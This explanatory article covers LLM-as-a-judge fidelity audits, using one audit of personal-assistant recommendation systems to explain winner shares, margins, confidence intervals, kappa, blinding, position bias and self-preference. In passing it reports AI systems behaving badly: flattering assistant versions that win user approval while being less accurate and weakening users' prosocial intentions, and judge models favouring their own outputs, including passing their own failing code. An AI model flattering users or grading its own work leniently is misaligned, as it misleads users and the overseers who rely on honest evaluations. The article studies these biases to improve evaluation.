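# Blinded language-model judges as a fidelity audit: winner shares, case-cluster bootstrap intervals and human validation

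## What a model-judge audit is, with one audit as the example

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares text from other AI systems. For example, a developer with two versions of a chatbot can put the same question to both and ask a third model which answer is better. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The method is appealing because essays, summaries and advice, unlike multiple-choice tests, have no answer key, so a person or a model has to read them.

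A fidelity audit uses model judges more narrowly. It starts from a reference, a text that states what a faithful output must do. The methods under comparison, called systems, each produce an output for every case in a test set. The judge reads the reference and the outputs without being told which system produced which, and picks the output that follows the reference best. This pick is called a winner selection. The auditors report the fraction of selections that went to each system, with a measure of how much those fractions might change with a different set of cases.

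*Recall Isn't Enough* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports an audit of this type. The audit is small, with ninety cases, three systems and two judges, and the paper gives enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the raw counts. The team's own system received half of the winner selections. Interpreting that share requires knowing what question the judges answered and doing a fair amount of arithmetic.

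### Where model judges came from

Before model judges, developers evaluated free text mainly by paying people to read it or by measuring its overlap with a reference answer, using metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. Overlap is a poor guide when a question has many good answers. People can recognize different good answers, but they are slow and expensive.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the practice and first tested it systematically, though they and others had already tried it informally. They had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions, then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to vote on pairs of answers. They also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, judge the answers. On the first part of each question, when GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two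 people. GPT-4 agreed at a similar rate with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots.

Judges then spread very quickly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) calls them the "dominant evaluation paradigm" for many text-generation tasks. It reports that in November 2025 the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, held 650 papers whose title or abstract paired language models with judging or evaluation. The reasons are mostly practical. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) list flexibility, scale and low cost, along with the judges' reported agreement with people. They also worry about how easy judges are to use. Recruiting human raters forces a researcher to decide what the raters should look for and who they should be, whereas anyone can send a vague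 prompt to a model and get a number back.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues offered the judge as a "scalable and explainable way to approximate human preferences", and they tested it against human preferences. They acknowledged that its single verdict combined accuracy, relevance and creativity. A model that predicts which chatbot answer people will like may or may not be good at checking an output against a list of requirements. Their paper does include a precursor of that checking task. On ten mathematics problems, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a worked solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. Giving the judge something to check against therefore helped a lot, at least on mathematics problems.

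### Scoring, choosing between two, choosing among several

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts model judging into three forms. The model scores a single output in pointwise judging, picks the better of two in pairwise judging, and ranks several in listwise judging. An audit in which the model picks the best of three outputs is a reduced form of listwise judging, since it records only the top of the ranking.

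One difference is the number of calls the judge needs. To compare ten systems on one case, a judge needs ten calls if it scores each output separately and 45 if it compares every pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. A listwise judge needs one long call. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) makes the same comparison and adds that the listwise form gives the judge the most context. In an audit the size of Tang and colleagues', with three systems, the saving is trivial and would not be enough to decide which form to use.

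Scoring outputs separately and comparing them directly can also lead to different verdicts. A judge that scores outputs separately tends to use few distinct numbers, so many outputs tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both ways. Separate scores left 59.8% of the pairs tied, while asking directly which answer was better left 3.9% tied. Scoring had tied 3,662 pairs in which the benchmark's own labels favoured one answer. On those pairs, the direct comparison named a winner nearly every time and agreed with the labels in 78.5% of cases, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't record.

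A forced choice also leads judges to act on differences that should not count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, built pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, and told four open-weight judges to assess only how well the answers followed those instructions. When the judges scored each answer separately, they correctly gave equal scores to between 85% and 93% of the pairs. When they compared the two answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although a tie was an option. In a further test, the researchers rewrote the losing answer of a pair in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. This reversed the verdict in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and about 9% of comparisons by score.

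These two sets of results are more compatible than they might seem, because comparison makes a judge more sensitive to both substance and tone. Tripathi and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better on their test. Still, a table of winner selections doesn't show how much better each winner was judged to be, because a slight preference and a strong one each count as one selection.

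### Fidelity, preference and decision quality

Fidelity is how well an output follows the reference. A careful reader can mostly judge it from the two texts alone, by checking whether the output meets each requirement in the reference. Decision quality is how well things turn out for the person who acts on the output. Human preference is which output people pick when they see the alternatives.

An invented case shows how the three can differ. Maria asks an assistant to find her a flat. She has confirmed that the rent must be at most £1,200 a month and the lease no longer than twelve months, and the reference repeats both conditions. Three systems respond to her request.

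- Output A recommends a flat at £1,180 with a twelve-month lease, in two dry sentences. The flat is badly insulated, and heating will add £150 a month.
- Output B recommends the flat that Maria already had her eye on, praises her taste and writes charmingly about the neighbourhood. The rent is £1,190 and the lease runs for two years.
- Output C recommends a flat at £1,240 with a twelve-month lease and heating included.

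A fidelity judge should select A, the only output that keeps both conditions. A panel of readers may well like B best. After a year Maria would have been better off with C, which costs £1,240 in total against £1,330 for A and does not tie her to a second year. None of these verdicts is a mistake, because each answers a different question. A fidelity audit tests only which output keeps the conditions.

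Experiments have found similar gaps with real users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several personalities by changing its instructions. In a quiz where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, and the most flattering version 8.7%. About 400 people then used the assistants, half of them to discuss policy questions and half to improve an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality, but this result is weaker evidence than the ratings, because there were only about fifty people per version and a language model graded the emails.

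People's ratings of advice can also differ from its effect on their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations were much the same in all three groups. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of advice on personal conflicts, flattery did change people's intentions. Based on the study's regressions, users rated flattering responses 0.38 points higher for quality, but said they were 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship after receiving them.

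So an auditor has to decide in advance which of these properties the judge's number is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a scheme for this from political science. A researcher first chooses one definition of a loose idea (the "systematized concept"), then an indicator to measure it, and the indicator produces scores. The measurement is valid if the scores track the definition. In a fidelity audit, the definition is "follows this reference", the indicator is the judge together with its prompt, and the scores are the winner selections. The audit doesn't measure users' satisfaction or their later lives, even if its result is given a name that suggests it does.

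### The audit by Tang and colleagues

Tang and colleagues study assistants that advise the same person over a long period and collect a large file on them. They argue that many failures occur after the assistant has retrieved facts from the file, when it commits to a recommendation. Much research instead treats the task as a memory problem, in which the assistant must find the right facts. When making a recommendation, the assistant may treat a passing hint as a firm rule, lose a rare but decisive fact, overlook what an earlier choice obliges the user to do, or recommend something when no option fits.

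The audit compares three systems. Raw prompt stuffing puts the user's whole profile in the prompt and leaves the model to work out what matters. The validator-only system makes the model put its recommendation into a structured form, and a program then rejects any recommendation that breaks a condition the user has confirmed. The CBEA+LCV runtime, the paper's own method, adds a selection step before validation. In this step, Contract-Bounded Evidence Activation (CBEA) picks a limited set of facts from the profile, giving priority to those that the confirmed conditions call for. Lexicographic Commitment Validation (LCV) then checks the candidate recommendations in strict order, starting with hard conditions, then required evidence, then general usefulness. If no candidate passes, the assistant must ask a question, decline, or invite the user to revise a condition.

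In one synthetic case, a user is weighing a job that would mean moving house. The user has ruled out new unsecured debt, has to keep a weekly caring commitment, and does not want the assistant to assume that a partner agrees. The file contains the job offer and the caring schedule but nothing about whether the partner could provide backup care. A fluent assistant could easily write three persuasive paragraphs in favour of moving, but a faithful one asks about backup care before it recommends anything.

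Most of the paper's evidence comes from automatic checks on 360 such cases. CBEA+LCV produced a structured recommendation in half of them and failed none of the checks. Raw prompt stuffing produced one in 78% of cases and broke a hard condition in about 13% of those. The comparison favours CBEA+LCV, which was designed around those checks, and Tang and colleagues are open about what the method loses. It recalled about 1% of the facts that were visible in the user's text but that nobody had turned into a formal condition or piece of evidence, while raw prompt stuffing recalled 53%. A user might care about some of the lost facts, but a judge who looks only for faithfulness to the confirmed conditions has little reason to penalise their absence.

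The automatic checks are also limited because they examine the structured recommendation, while the user reads prose. A valid recommendation can be turned into a paragraph that hints at something the conditions forbid, and checks on structured fields won't detect it. Someone has to read the paragraph, so Tang and colleagues used two models as judges.

The audit used 90 held-out cases. For each one, both judges received the outputs of all three systems under neutral labels, along with a plain-English reference. The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, two models from Chinese laboratories whose weights anyone can download. Both ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word each time, so that repeated runs vary as little as possible. Each judge did two things per case:

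- It scored every output from 0 to 2 on six dimensions: constraint fidelity, evidence coverage, consequence continuity (whether the output respects what earlier choices entail), handling of cases with no feasible option, appropriate personalization, and surface coherence.
- It made one winner selection, naming the most faithful of the three outputs or declaring a tie.

Each judge gave 1,620 scores, rating three outputs on six dimensions in each of 90 cases. The judges also made 180 selections in all, two per case. The headline result is based on the selections, which matters because raw prompt stuffing had a slightly higher average score than CBEA+LCV.

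### The 180 selections, and what a margin is

A system's winner share is the fraction of all winner selections that it received. Tang and colleagues publish the shares as decimals, but multiplying each by 180 gives a whole number to within rounding, so the underlying counts are clear.

| Outcome | Winner selections | Winner share |
|---|---|---|
| CBEA+LCV | 90 | 50.0% |
| Raw prompt stuffing | 55 | 30.6% |
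| Validator-only | 32 | 17.8% |
| Tie | 3 | 1.7% |
| Total | 180 | 100% |

Ties stay in the denominator. There are so few here that excluding them would make little difference, giving CBEA+LCV a share of 90 out of 177, or 50.8%. The choice of denominator would matter more in an audit with many ties.

With three systems to choose from, a judge that picked at random and never declared a tie would select each one about a third of the time, or 60 times out of 180. CBEA+LCV received 90 selections (50%), raw prompt stuffing slightly fewer than 60, and the validator-only system about 30.

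The margin between two systems is the difference between their winner shares. For CBEA+LCV and raw prompt stuffing, it is (90 − 55) / 180, or 19.4 percentage points. The judges chose among three outputs each time, so this margin is not the result of a head-to-head comparison. The 32 selections of the validator-only output and the three ties don't show which of these two systems' outputs the judge would have ranked higher.

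The published counts still put bounds on how CBEA+LCV would do against raw prompt stuffing alone, if we assume that a judge who named either one best of three would also choose it over the other in a direct comparison. CBEA+LCV would then get 90 selections and raw prompt stuffing 55, while the remaining 35 could go either way. If all 35 went to raw prompt stuffing, the two would tie at 90. If all 35 went to CBEA+LCV, it would win 125 to 55. The counts are therefore compatible with a win rate for CBEA+LCV anywhere from 50% to 69.4%. Dropping the 35 and dividing 90 by 145 gives 62.1%, but that assumes the undecided selections would split in the same proportion as the rest.

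The assumption behind those bounds is itself slightly too strong. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a judge's ranking of two answers stays the same when a third answer changes. With a Llama 3 model of 70 billion parameters as the judge, swapping the third answer reversed the order of the other two in 7.1% of cases when the swapped answer came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first. For a smaller model from the same family, the rates were 10.5% and 17.0%. The validator-only output may therefore have changed some choices between the other two. Measuring the head-to-head win rate of CBEA+LCV over raw prompt stuffing would require showing judges only those two outputs.

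The margin is still a meaningful measure of how much more often judges called one system the best of these three, but it depends on which systems are compared. If the auditors had replaced the validator-only system with a near-copy of CBEA+LCV, the two would probably have split the same selections between them. CBEA+LCV's margin over raw prompt stuffing could then have shrunk or changed sign, even with no change in either of those systems.

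### Confidence intervals and kappa

The audit's ninety cases are a sample. Ninety others of the same kind would have given CBEA+LCV a share somewhat different from 50.0%, and a confidence interval shows how different it might plausibly have been. The interval is a range around the observed share, computed from the data by a fixed method. If researchers repeatedly drew new samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share. People often misread the 95% as the chance that one particular interval contains it.

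Tang and colleagues report an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for CBEA+LCV's share and 5.0 to 33.9 points for its margin over raw prompt stuffing. The "true value" here is what these same two judges would select over an endless supply of similar cases. The intervals account for chance in which cases were sampled. If both judges unduly favor, say, outputs that ask a clarifying question, that bias is in every sample, and the interval will narrow around the wrong answer as the number of cases grows.

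Agreement between judges needs a statistic of its own. The two judges in the audit named the same winner in 60% of cases, and that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have coincided by luck. Chance-corrected agreement takes the luck out. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the fraction of items on which two judges give the same verdict. The expected agreement, p_e, is the fraction on which they would agree by chance if each judge kept its verdict frequencies but assigned verdicts to items at random. It equals the sum, over all possible verdicts, of the product of the two judges' frequencies for that verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

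Suppose two judges each pick system X in 80% of cases and system Y in 20%. By chance, they would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If they actually agree in 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which means they close only a little more than a third of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

The number of possible verdicts matters for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues' 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people excludes ties, so two random judges would agree half the time. When ties count as a third verdict, the agreement drops to 66% and the random level to a third. If we use these random levels as a rough substitute for a properly calculated p_e, chance-corrected agreement is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

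## What the judge is shown and what is hidden from it

A model judge gets almost all its information about a case from its prompt. The prompt can include the case, the outputs being compared, a rubric listing the qualities to score, and the reference. An auditor can spoil the comparison by omitting evidence the judge needs or including a clue about which system wrote each output.

Tang and colleagues gave their judges the outputs, the rubric and the reference. They withheld the method names, the results of the automatic checks and the oracle labels. The oracle labels are the answer key for each synthetic case. They record which conditions the user had confirmed, which facts a good answer needed, which options were feasible, and whether the assistant should have recommended anything.

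Hiding the names and scores is easy to justify, since a judge could rely on either instead of reading. Hiding the answer key is harder to justify. The team wanted the judge to read the prose that the automatic checks can't cover, and a judge that saw the key would mostly repeat those checks. But a judge that can't see it has to work out whether the user's conditions left any option open. Judges can do badly at this kind of task, as GPT-4 did when it marked mathematics problems without a worked solution.

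### What judges miss without the evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a judge misses when it cannot see the source. They ran the same model twice on each item, with the same instructions. The first time, it saw only the output or, in some tests, the output and the question. The second time, it also saw the material that the output had to respect. In one item, an assistant had looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and told the user that the passages it had found did not settle the question. Without the passages, the judge found no fault in any of three runs with this answer, which does read like sensible caution. With the passages, the judge pointed out that the first passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

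Their cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much per token as the cheapest, but without the document all three scored within 0.022 of each other.

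A judge without the source can also raise too many false alarms. On news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the wrong ones. The source can be short. In a question-answering test, showing the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. Showing it the source for a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

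Some of these figures depend on a second model that matched the judge's complaints to known errors. Under a stricter matching rule, having the source no longer helped the judge find more errors on one dataset. The result on the 1,100 labelled claims is the safest because it needs no matching. Kumar and colleagues also derived many predictions from a theory of regulation and recorded them in advance, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met their own standard. The measured gap between judging with and without the source doesn't depend on that theory.

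A judge auditing fidelity needs to see the user's requirements. In a follow-up experiment, the judge saw a user's request with every requirement on format, length and wording removed. The share of requirements a model met fell by 8 points when it revised its answers on this judge's advice, but rose by about 6 points when it was told to revise without advice.

Tang and colleagues' judges had a reference, but the paper doesn't mention the user's profile when it describes what they received. If the profile was missing, a judge could see that an output broke a stated condition, but couldn't tell whether the user had said that a sister could help with the caring. It also couldn't credit raw prompt stuffing for picking up a relevant fact that the reference left out, or catch it inventing one. Missed credit would count against raw prompt stuffing and missed inventions would count in its favor, and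 the published results don't show which effect was larger.

### What the rubric and the reference measure

Kumar and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of evidence and stated requirements. On 166 answers, they independently varied whether the judge saw the source and whether it saw a list of what counts as a defect. The source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, while the list did most to reduce false alarms. They chose this breakdown after a planned one had failed, so the result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a reference's role in determining what counts as a fault.

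In an example from Tang and colleagues, a user is weighing a job that would mean moving house. Two different references could be written for this case. Under the first, the assistant should recommend nothing until it has every fact that the decision depends on. Under the second, it should use everything the user has mentioned and leave the user with something to act on. An output that asks about backup care wins under the first reference, while a detailed comparison of moving and staying probably wins under the second. Both references are reasonable descriptions of faithful advice, so a judge that made no mistakes could still report different winners for the same outputs, depending on which reference it was given.

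This gives a team that audits its own method a good deal of influence over the result, even if it acts in good faith. In Tang and colleagues' audit, five of the six rubric dimensions correspond to things CBEA+LCV was built to do, from keeping the confirmed conditions to leaving out irrelevant personal detail. The exception is surface coherence. No dimension directly measures recall of the informal facts, on which raw prompt stuffing did far better.

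The rubric scores nevertheless show little sign of bias toward CBEA+LCV. Both judges rated raw prompt stuffing slightly above it on evidence coverage and consequence continuity, two dimensions that CBEA+LCV was designed for. But the headline result rests on the winner selections, where the reference probably matters more. The paper calls it a "runtime-control" reference, the same term it uses for what the method provides, but doesn't print the text. An auditor could test the reference's influence by asking someone who has not seen the systems to write a second one from the user's own statements, then running the judges again. If the winner shares change a lot, they depend on the reference's wording.

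Some auditors give the judge a sample answer instead of a list of requirements. Kumar and colleagues found that this can make the judge less accurate when many different answers are acceptable. On the news summaries, showing the judge the article raised its balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769, but adding a correct, human-written summary lowered it to 0.618. The judge apparently treated sentences as errors when the sample summary did not cover them. On questions with a single right answer, a sample answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 when the judge had no other evidence. Personal advice is more like the summaries, so a list of requirements is safer.

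### What blinding leaves visible

Blinding removes the system's name from an output but leaves the length, layout, tone and kind of response visible to the judge. A system that always answers in bullet points, or often asks a question instead of answering, still has a recognisable habit.

In Tang and colleagues' main experiment, the validator-only system made a structured recommendation in 40% of cases, CBEA+LCV in 50% and raw prompt stuffing in 78%. If the audited outputs followed the same rates, only about one in six outputs without a recommendation would come from raw prompt stuffing. Even without knowing the systems' names, a judge that tends to rate a clarifying question as the more faithful response can favor CBEA+LCV in half of the cases and raw prompt stuffing in about a fifth.

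Better blinding can't remove this difference, because the decision whether to recommend is part of what the judge has to assess. Declining is often correct, but a benchmark version of the system that received ideal evidence made a recommendation in 220 of the 360 cases, while CBEA+LCV made one in 180. CBEA+LCV therefore declined in at least 40 cases where the benchmark version made a recommendation. A judge biased toward caution would favor CBEA+LCV in those cases too.

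### Self-preference without names

The best-studied leak occurs when a judge assesses text from its own model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour such text more than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested it on 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question and then served as judges. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question together, without names and in random order. It scored them on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst with no ties.

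The main measure holds the answer fixed and changes only the judge. For judge *j* and question *q*, with *J* judges in all, it is

D = (1 / (J − 1)) Σ r_k − r_j

where r_j is the rank that judge *j* gives its own model's answer, r_k is the rank that another judge *k* gives the same answer, and the sum runs over the other judges. If the seven outside judges put an answer in place 4.2 on average and its own model's judge puts it third, D is 1.2. A strong model gets no penalty for writing good answers, because the outside judges rank those answers highly too.

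On average, judges placed their own model's answers 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges showed this difference, but its size varied widely.

| Judge | Average rank of its model's answers, all judges | Rivals it ranked below its own answer | Positions gained from its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
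| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

The third column shows why a simple win rate is a poor measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer above its rivals' answers, but most other judges also put that answer first. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answer below its rivals' answers, yet placed it higher than the outside judges did.

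The ranking format accounts for some of the 1.22. When a judge lifts its own answer by one place, another answer must drop by one, so each judge's self-preference also worsens the other models' outside ranks. Averaged over eight judges, this inflates the measure by a seventh. Assuming the judges would otherwise have agreed on average, they lifted their own answers by about 1.07 places.

Ansari and colleagues then repeated the judging on 200 of the questions with the model's name shown on every answer. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, a change of −0.094 with an interval of −0.148 to −0.040, so hiding the names had not reduced the bias. The scoring criteria were not responsible either, because self-preference was 1.26 positions on 100 questions without any criteria. In a second task, the models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations and then judged the transcripts.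 The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

The most likely explanation is that a model writes what it considers a good answer and then judges by the same standard, which it can do without recognizing its own work. A judge may also sometimes be right about its own answer when the other seven are wrong. The study can't rule this out, because its physician review was incomplete and each model wrote only one answer per question.

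Experiments differ on whether judges favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted the equivalent rate for pairs of answers by other models. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The estimates ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method depends on the two scoring models to identify equally good answers, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. Still, this wide spread suggests that an auditor shouldn't assume one standard correction for self-preference will suit every judge.

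Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, went further and removed writing style altogether by having judges score sets of story elements instead of prose. Ten models, including both of Tang and colleagues' judges, each chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But self-preference was close to zero (+0.003 on a seven-point scale) once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those two included, the estimate was +0.18. The result suggests that a detectable trace of the source doesn't necessarily bias the judge.

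The researchers told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a set was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Among sets of similar quality, the "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly added points to sets labelled as its own, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mainly took points off sets labelled as another model's.

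This can be consistent with the small effect of names in the clinical study because the two labels give the judge different information. A judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" above an answer has to know that this is its own name, whereas "your own selection" tells it directly. The clinical answers also had a distinctive style, so a name may have added little. An audit prompt therefore shouldn't hint at authorship for only some outputs. A remark that applies equally to all three is less of a concern, because the judge only has to choose between them.

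### Self-preference when the criteria are objective

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own outputs even on criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether a piece of code passes a given test. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and measured how often the judge passed it anyway. The rate for the judge's own outputs divided by the rate for unrelated models' outputs is 1 if the judge is even-handed.

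On the formatting instructions, the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, though for most of them the excess could be due to chance. The bias was clearer on code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed and about 2% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of 20. That figure exaggerates the bias, because GPT-5 writes better code than most of the others and its remaining errors are harder to spot. On the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio was still 5.5. Favouritism isn't the only possible cause, since a judge that misunderstands a problem when writing code may well misunderstand it again when checking the code.

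Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference on the formatting instructions was considerably worse when judges compared two outputs than when they checked one output against the criteria. A fidelity audit in which judges pick winners therefore uses the form of judging more prone to self-preference, even if its reference is completely concrete.

### Checks an auditor can run

The most direct check on the blinding is to have the judge guess which system wrote an output. The auditor waits until all the verdicts are in, so that the question can't influence them, then opens a fresh session, shows the judge a few labelled examples from each system, and asks it to identify the source of a new output. With three systems and one output from each of 90 cases, random guessing would give about 30 correct answers, and would give 39 or more only about 3% of the time.

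A high score shows that the outputs still reveal their source, but not that this affected any verdict. The next step is to compare the verdicts on outputs the judge recognised with those on outputs it didn't. When Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written a program, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. In the story-element experiment, the judges showed almost no bias even though the sources were easy to identify statistically, which is a reason not to infer bias from the guess alone.

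A second check is to match the outputs on length and format. In the clinical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, even after Ansari and colleagues adjusted for which model had written it. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, so the difference may not all be bias. The auditor can recompute the winner shares using only cases with outputs of similar length, or have an unrelated model rewrite every output in the same format, as Chae and colleagues did with research proposals in a follow-up test. In a fidelity audit, someone then has to check the rewrites, because dropping a condition such as "only if your sister agrees" changes the content whose fidelity is being tested.

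For Tang and colleagues' systems, the most useful feature to match on would be whether the output makes a recommendation. The auditor could report the winner shares separately for cases in which both CBEA+LCV and raw prompt stuffing recommended something. At the rates from the main experiment, between about 25 and 45 of the 90 cases would qualify, enough to detect a large change in the margin but not a small one.

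The remaining precaution is to choose judges unrelated to the models that wrote the outputs. Tang and colleagues' audit appears to do this. In the main experiment, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote the outputs of all three systems, and the judges came from DeepSeek and Qwen. Because the systems shared one model, a judge's general bias toward MiniMax prose would also help all three about equally. It can be hard to tell whether models are related, though, since developers often train on text from other companies' models. If only a related judge is available, the auditor can have an outside judge assess the same outputs and check whether the related judge ranks its own model's work higher than the outside judge does.

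## How the winner is picked: order, ties, repeated runs and scores

The outputs have to appear in some order in the prompt, and a judge may favour one because of its place there. This tendency is called position bias. Hiding the systems' names doesn't reduce it, because the bias doesn't depend on which system wrote the output.

### How strongly order affects current judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. One of their test sets was 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer as often as the second. They measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half.

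| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Without ties, a bias of 0.192 means that the judge picked the output in one position about 69% of the time. The bottom four rows are the four most biased of all 21 judges. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3 8B are the only models in the study from the makers of Tang and colleagues' judges, but their scores are a poor guide to the newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are from the same family, yet their biases differ about sixtyfold. Norman and colleagues also switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, which may have changed the results. The table does show that an auditor has to measure or control position bias for the particular judge in use.

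Answer order tends to matter more when the comparison is hard. For the typical judge, swapping the answers changed the verdict on about 9% of MT-Bench pairs and about 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder items.

Ties may inflate some of the biases in the table. Without ties, a judge with a bias of 0.057 must change its verdict on at least 11.4% of pairs when the answers swap positions. Llama 3.3 70B had that bias on MT-Bench but changed its verdict on only 7.7% of pairs. Either ties or a difference between the two samples must explain the gap.

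### Random order or both orders

The auditor can use either of two standard remedies for order effects: shuffle the outputs for each case, or show the judge every pair in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree.

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 cases. It finds X better in 48 and Y better in 32, whatever order the outputs are shown in. In the other 20, it can't tell which is better and picks whichever output comes first.

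| Order of the outputs | X wins | Y wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Y always first | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| Random for each case | about 58 | about 42 | 0 |
| Both orders, with disagreements counted as ties | 48 | 32 | 20 |

With a fixed order, the auditor's choice of which system goes first decides which one wins. Shuffling the order turns the 20 undecided cases into coin tosses. Each system gets ten of them on average, which removes the bias, but in any single audit X could easily get as few as 6 or as many as 14, putting its lead over Y anywhere from 8 to 24 wins. Judging both orders takes twice as many calls and gives a lead of exactly 16, because the undecided cases become ties.

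Both remedies give the same average lead, but X's winner share is 58% with shuffling, 48% with both orders, and 60% with both orders if the auditor drops the ties. Two audits of the same systems with the same judge could therefore publish different shares, and a reader needs the number of ties to compare them.

Counting every disagreement as a tie also discards some information. A judge might give an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and only a 30% chance when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the judge favours that answer overall. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) keeps this information by averaging the two probabilities, which gives 60% here. It treats the verdict as less reliable the closer the average is to 50%, and the judge abstains when the average is too close.

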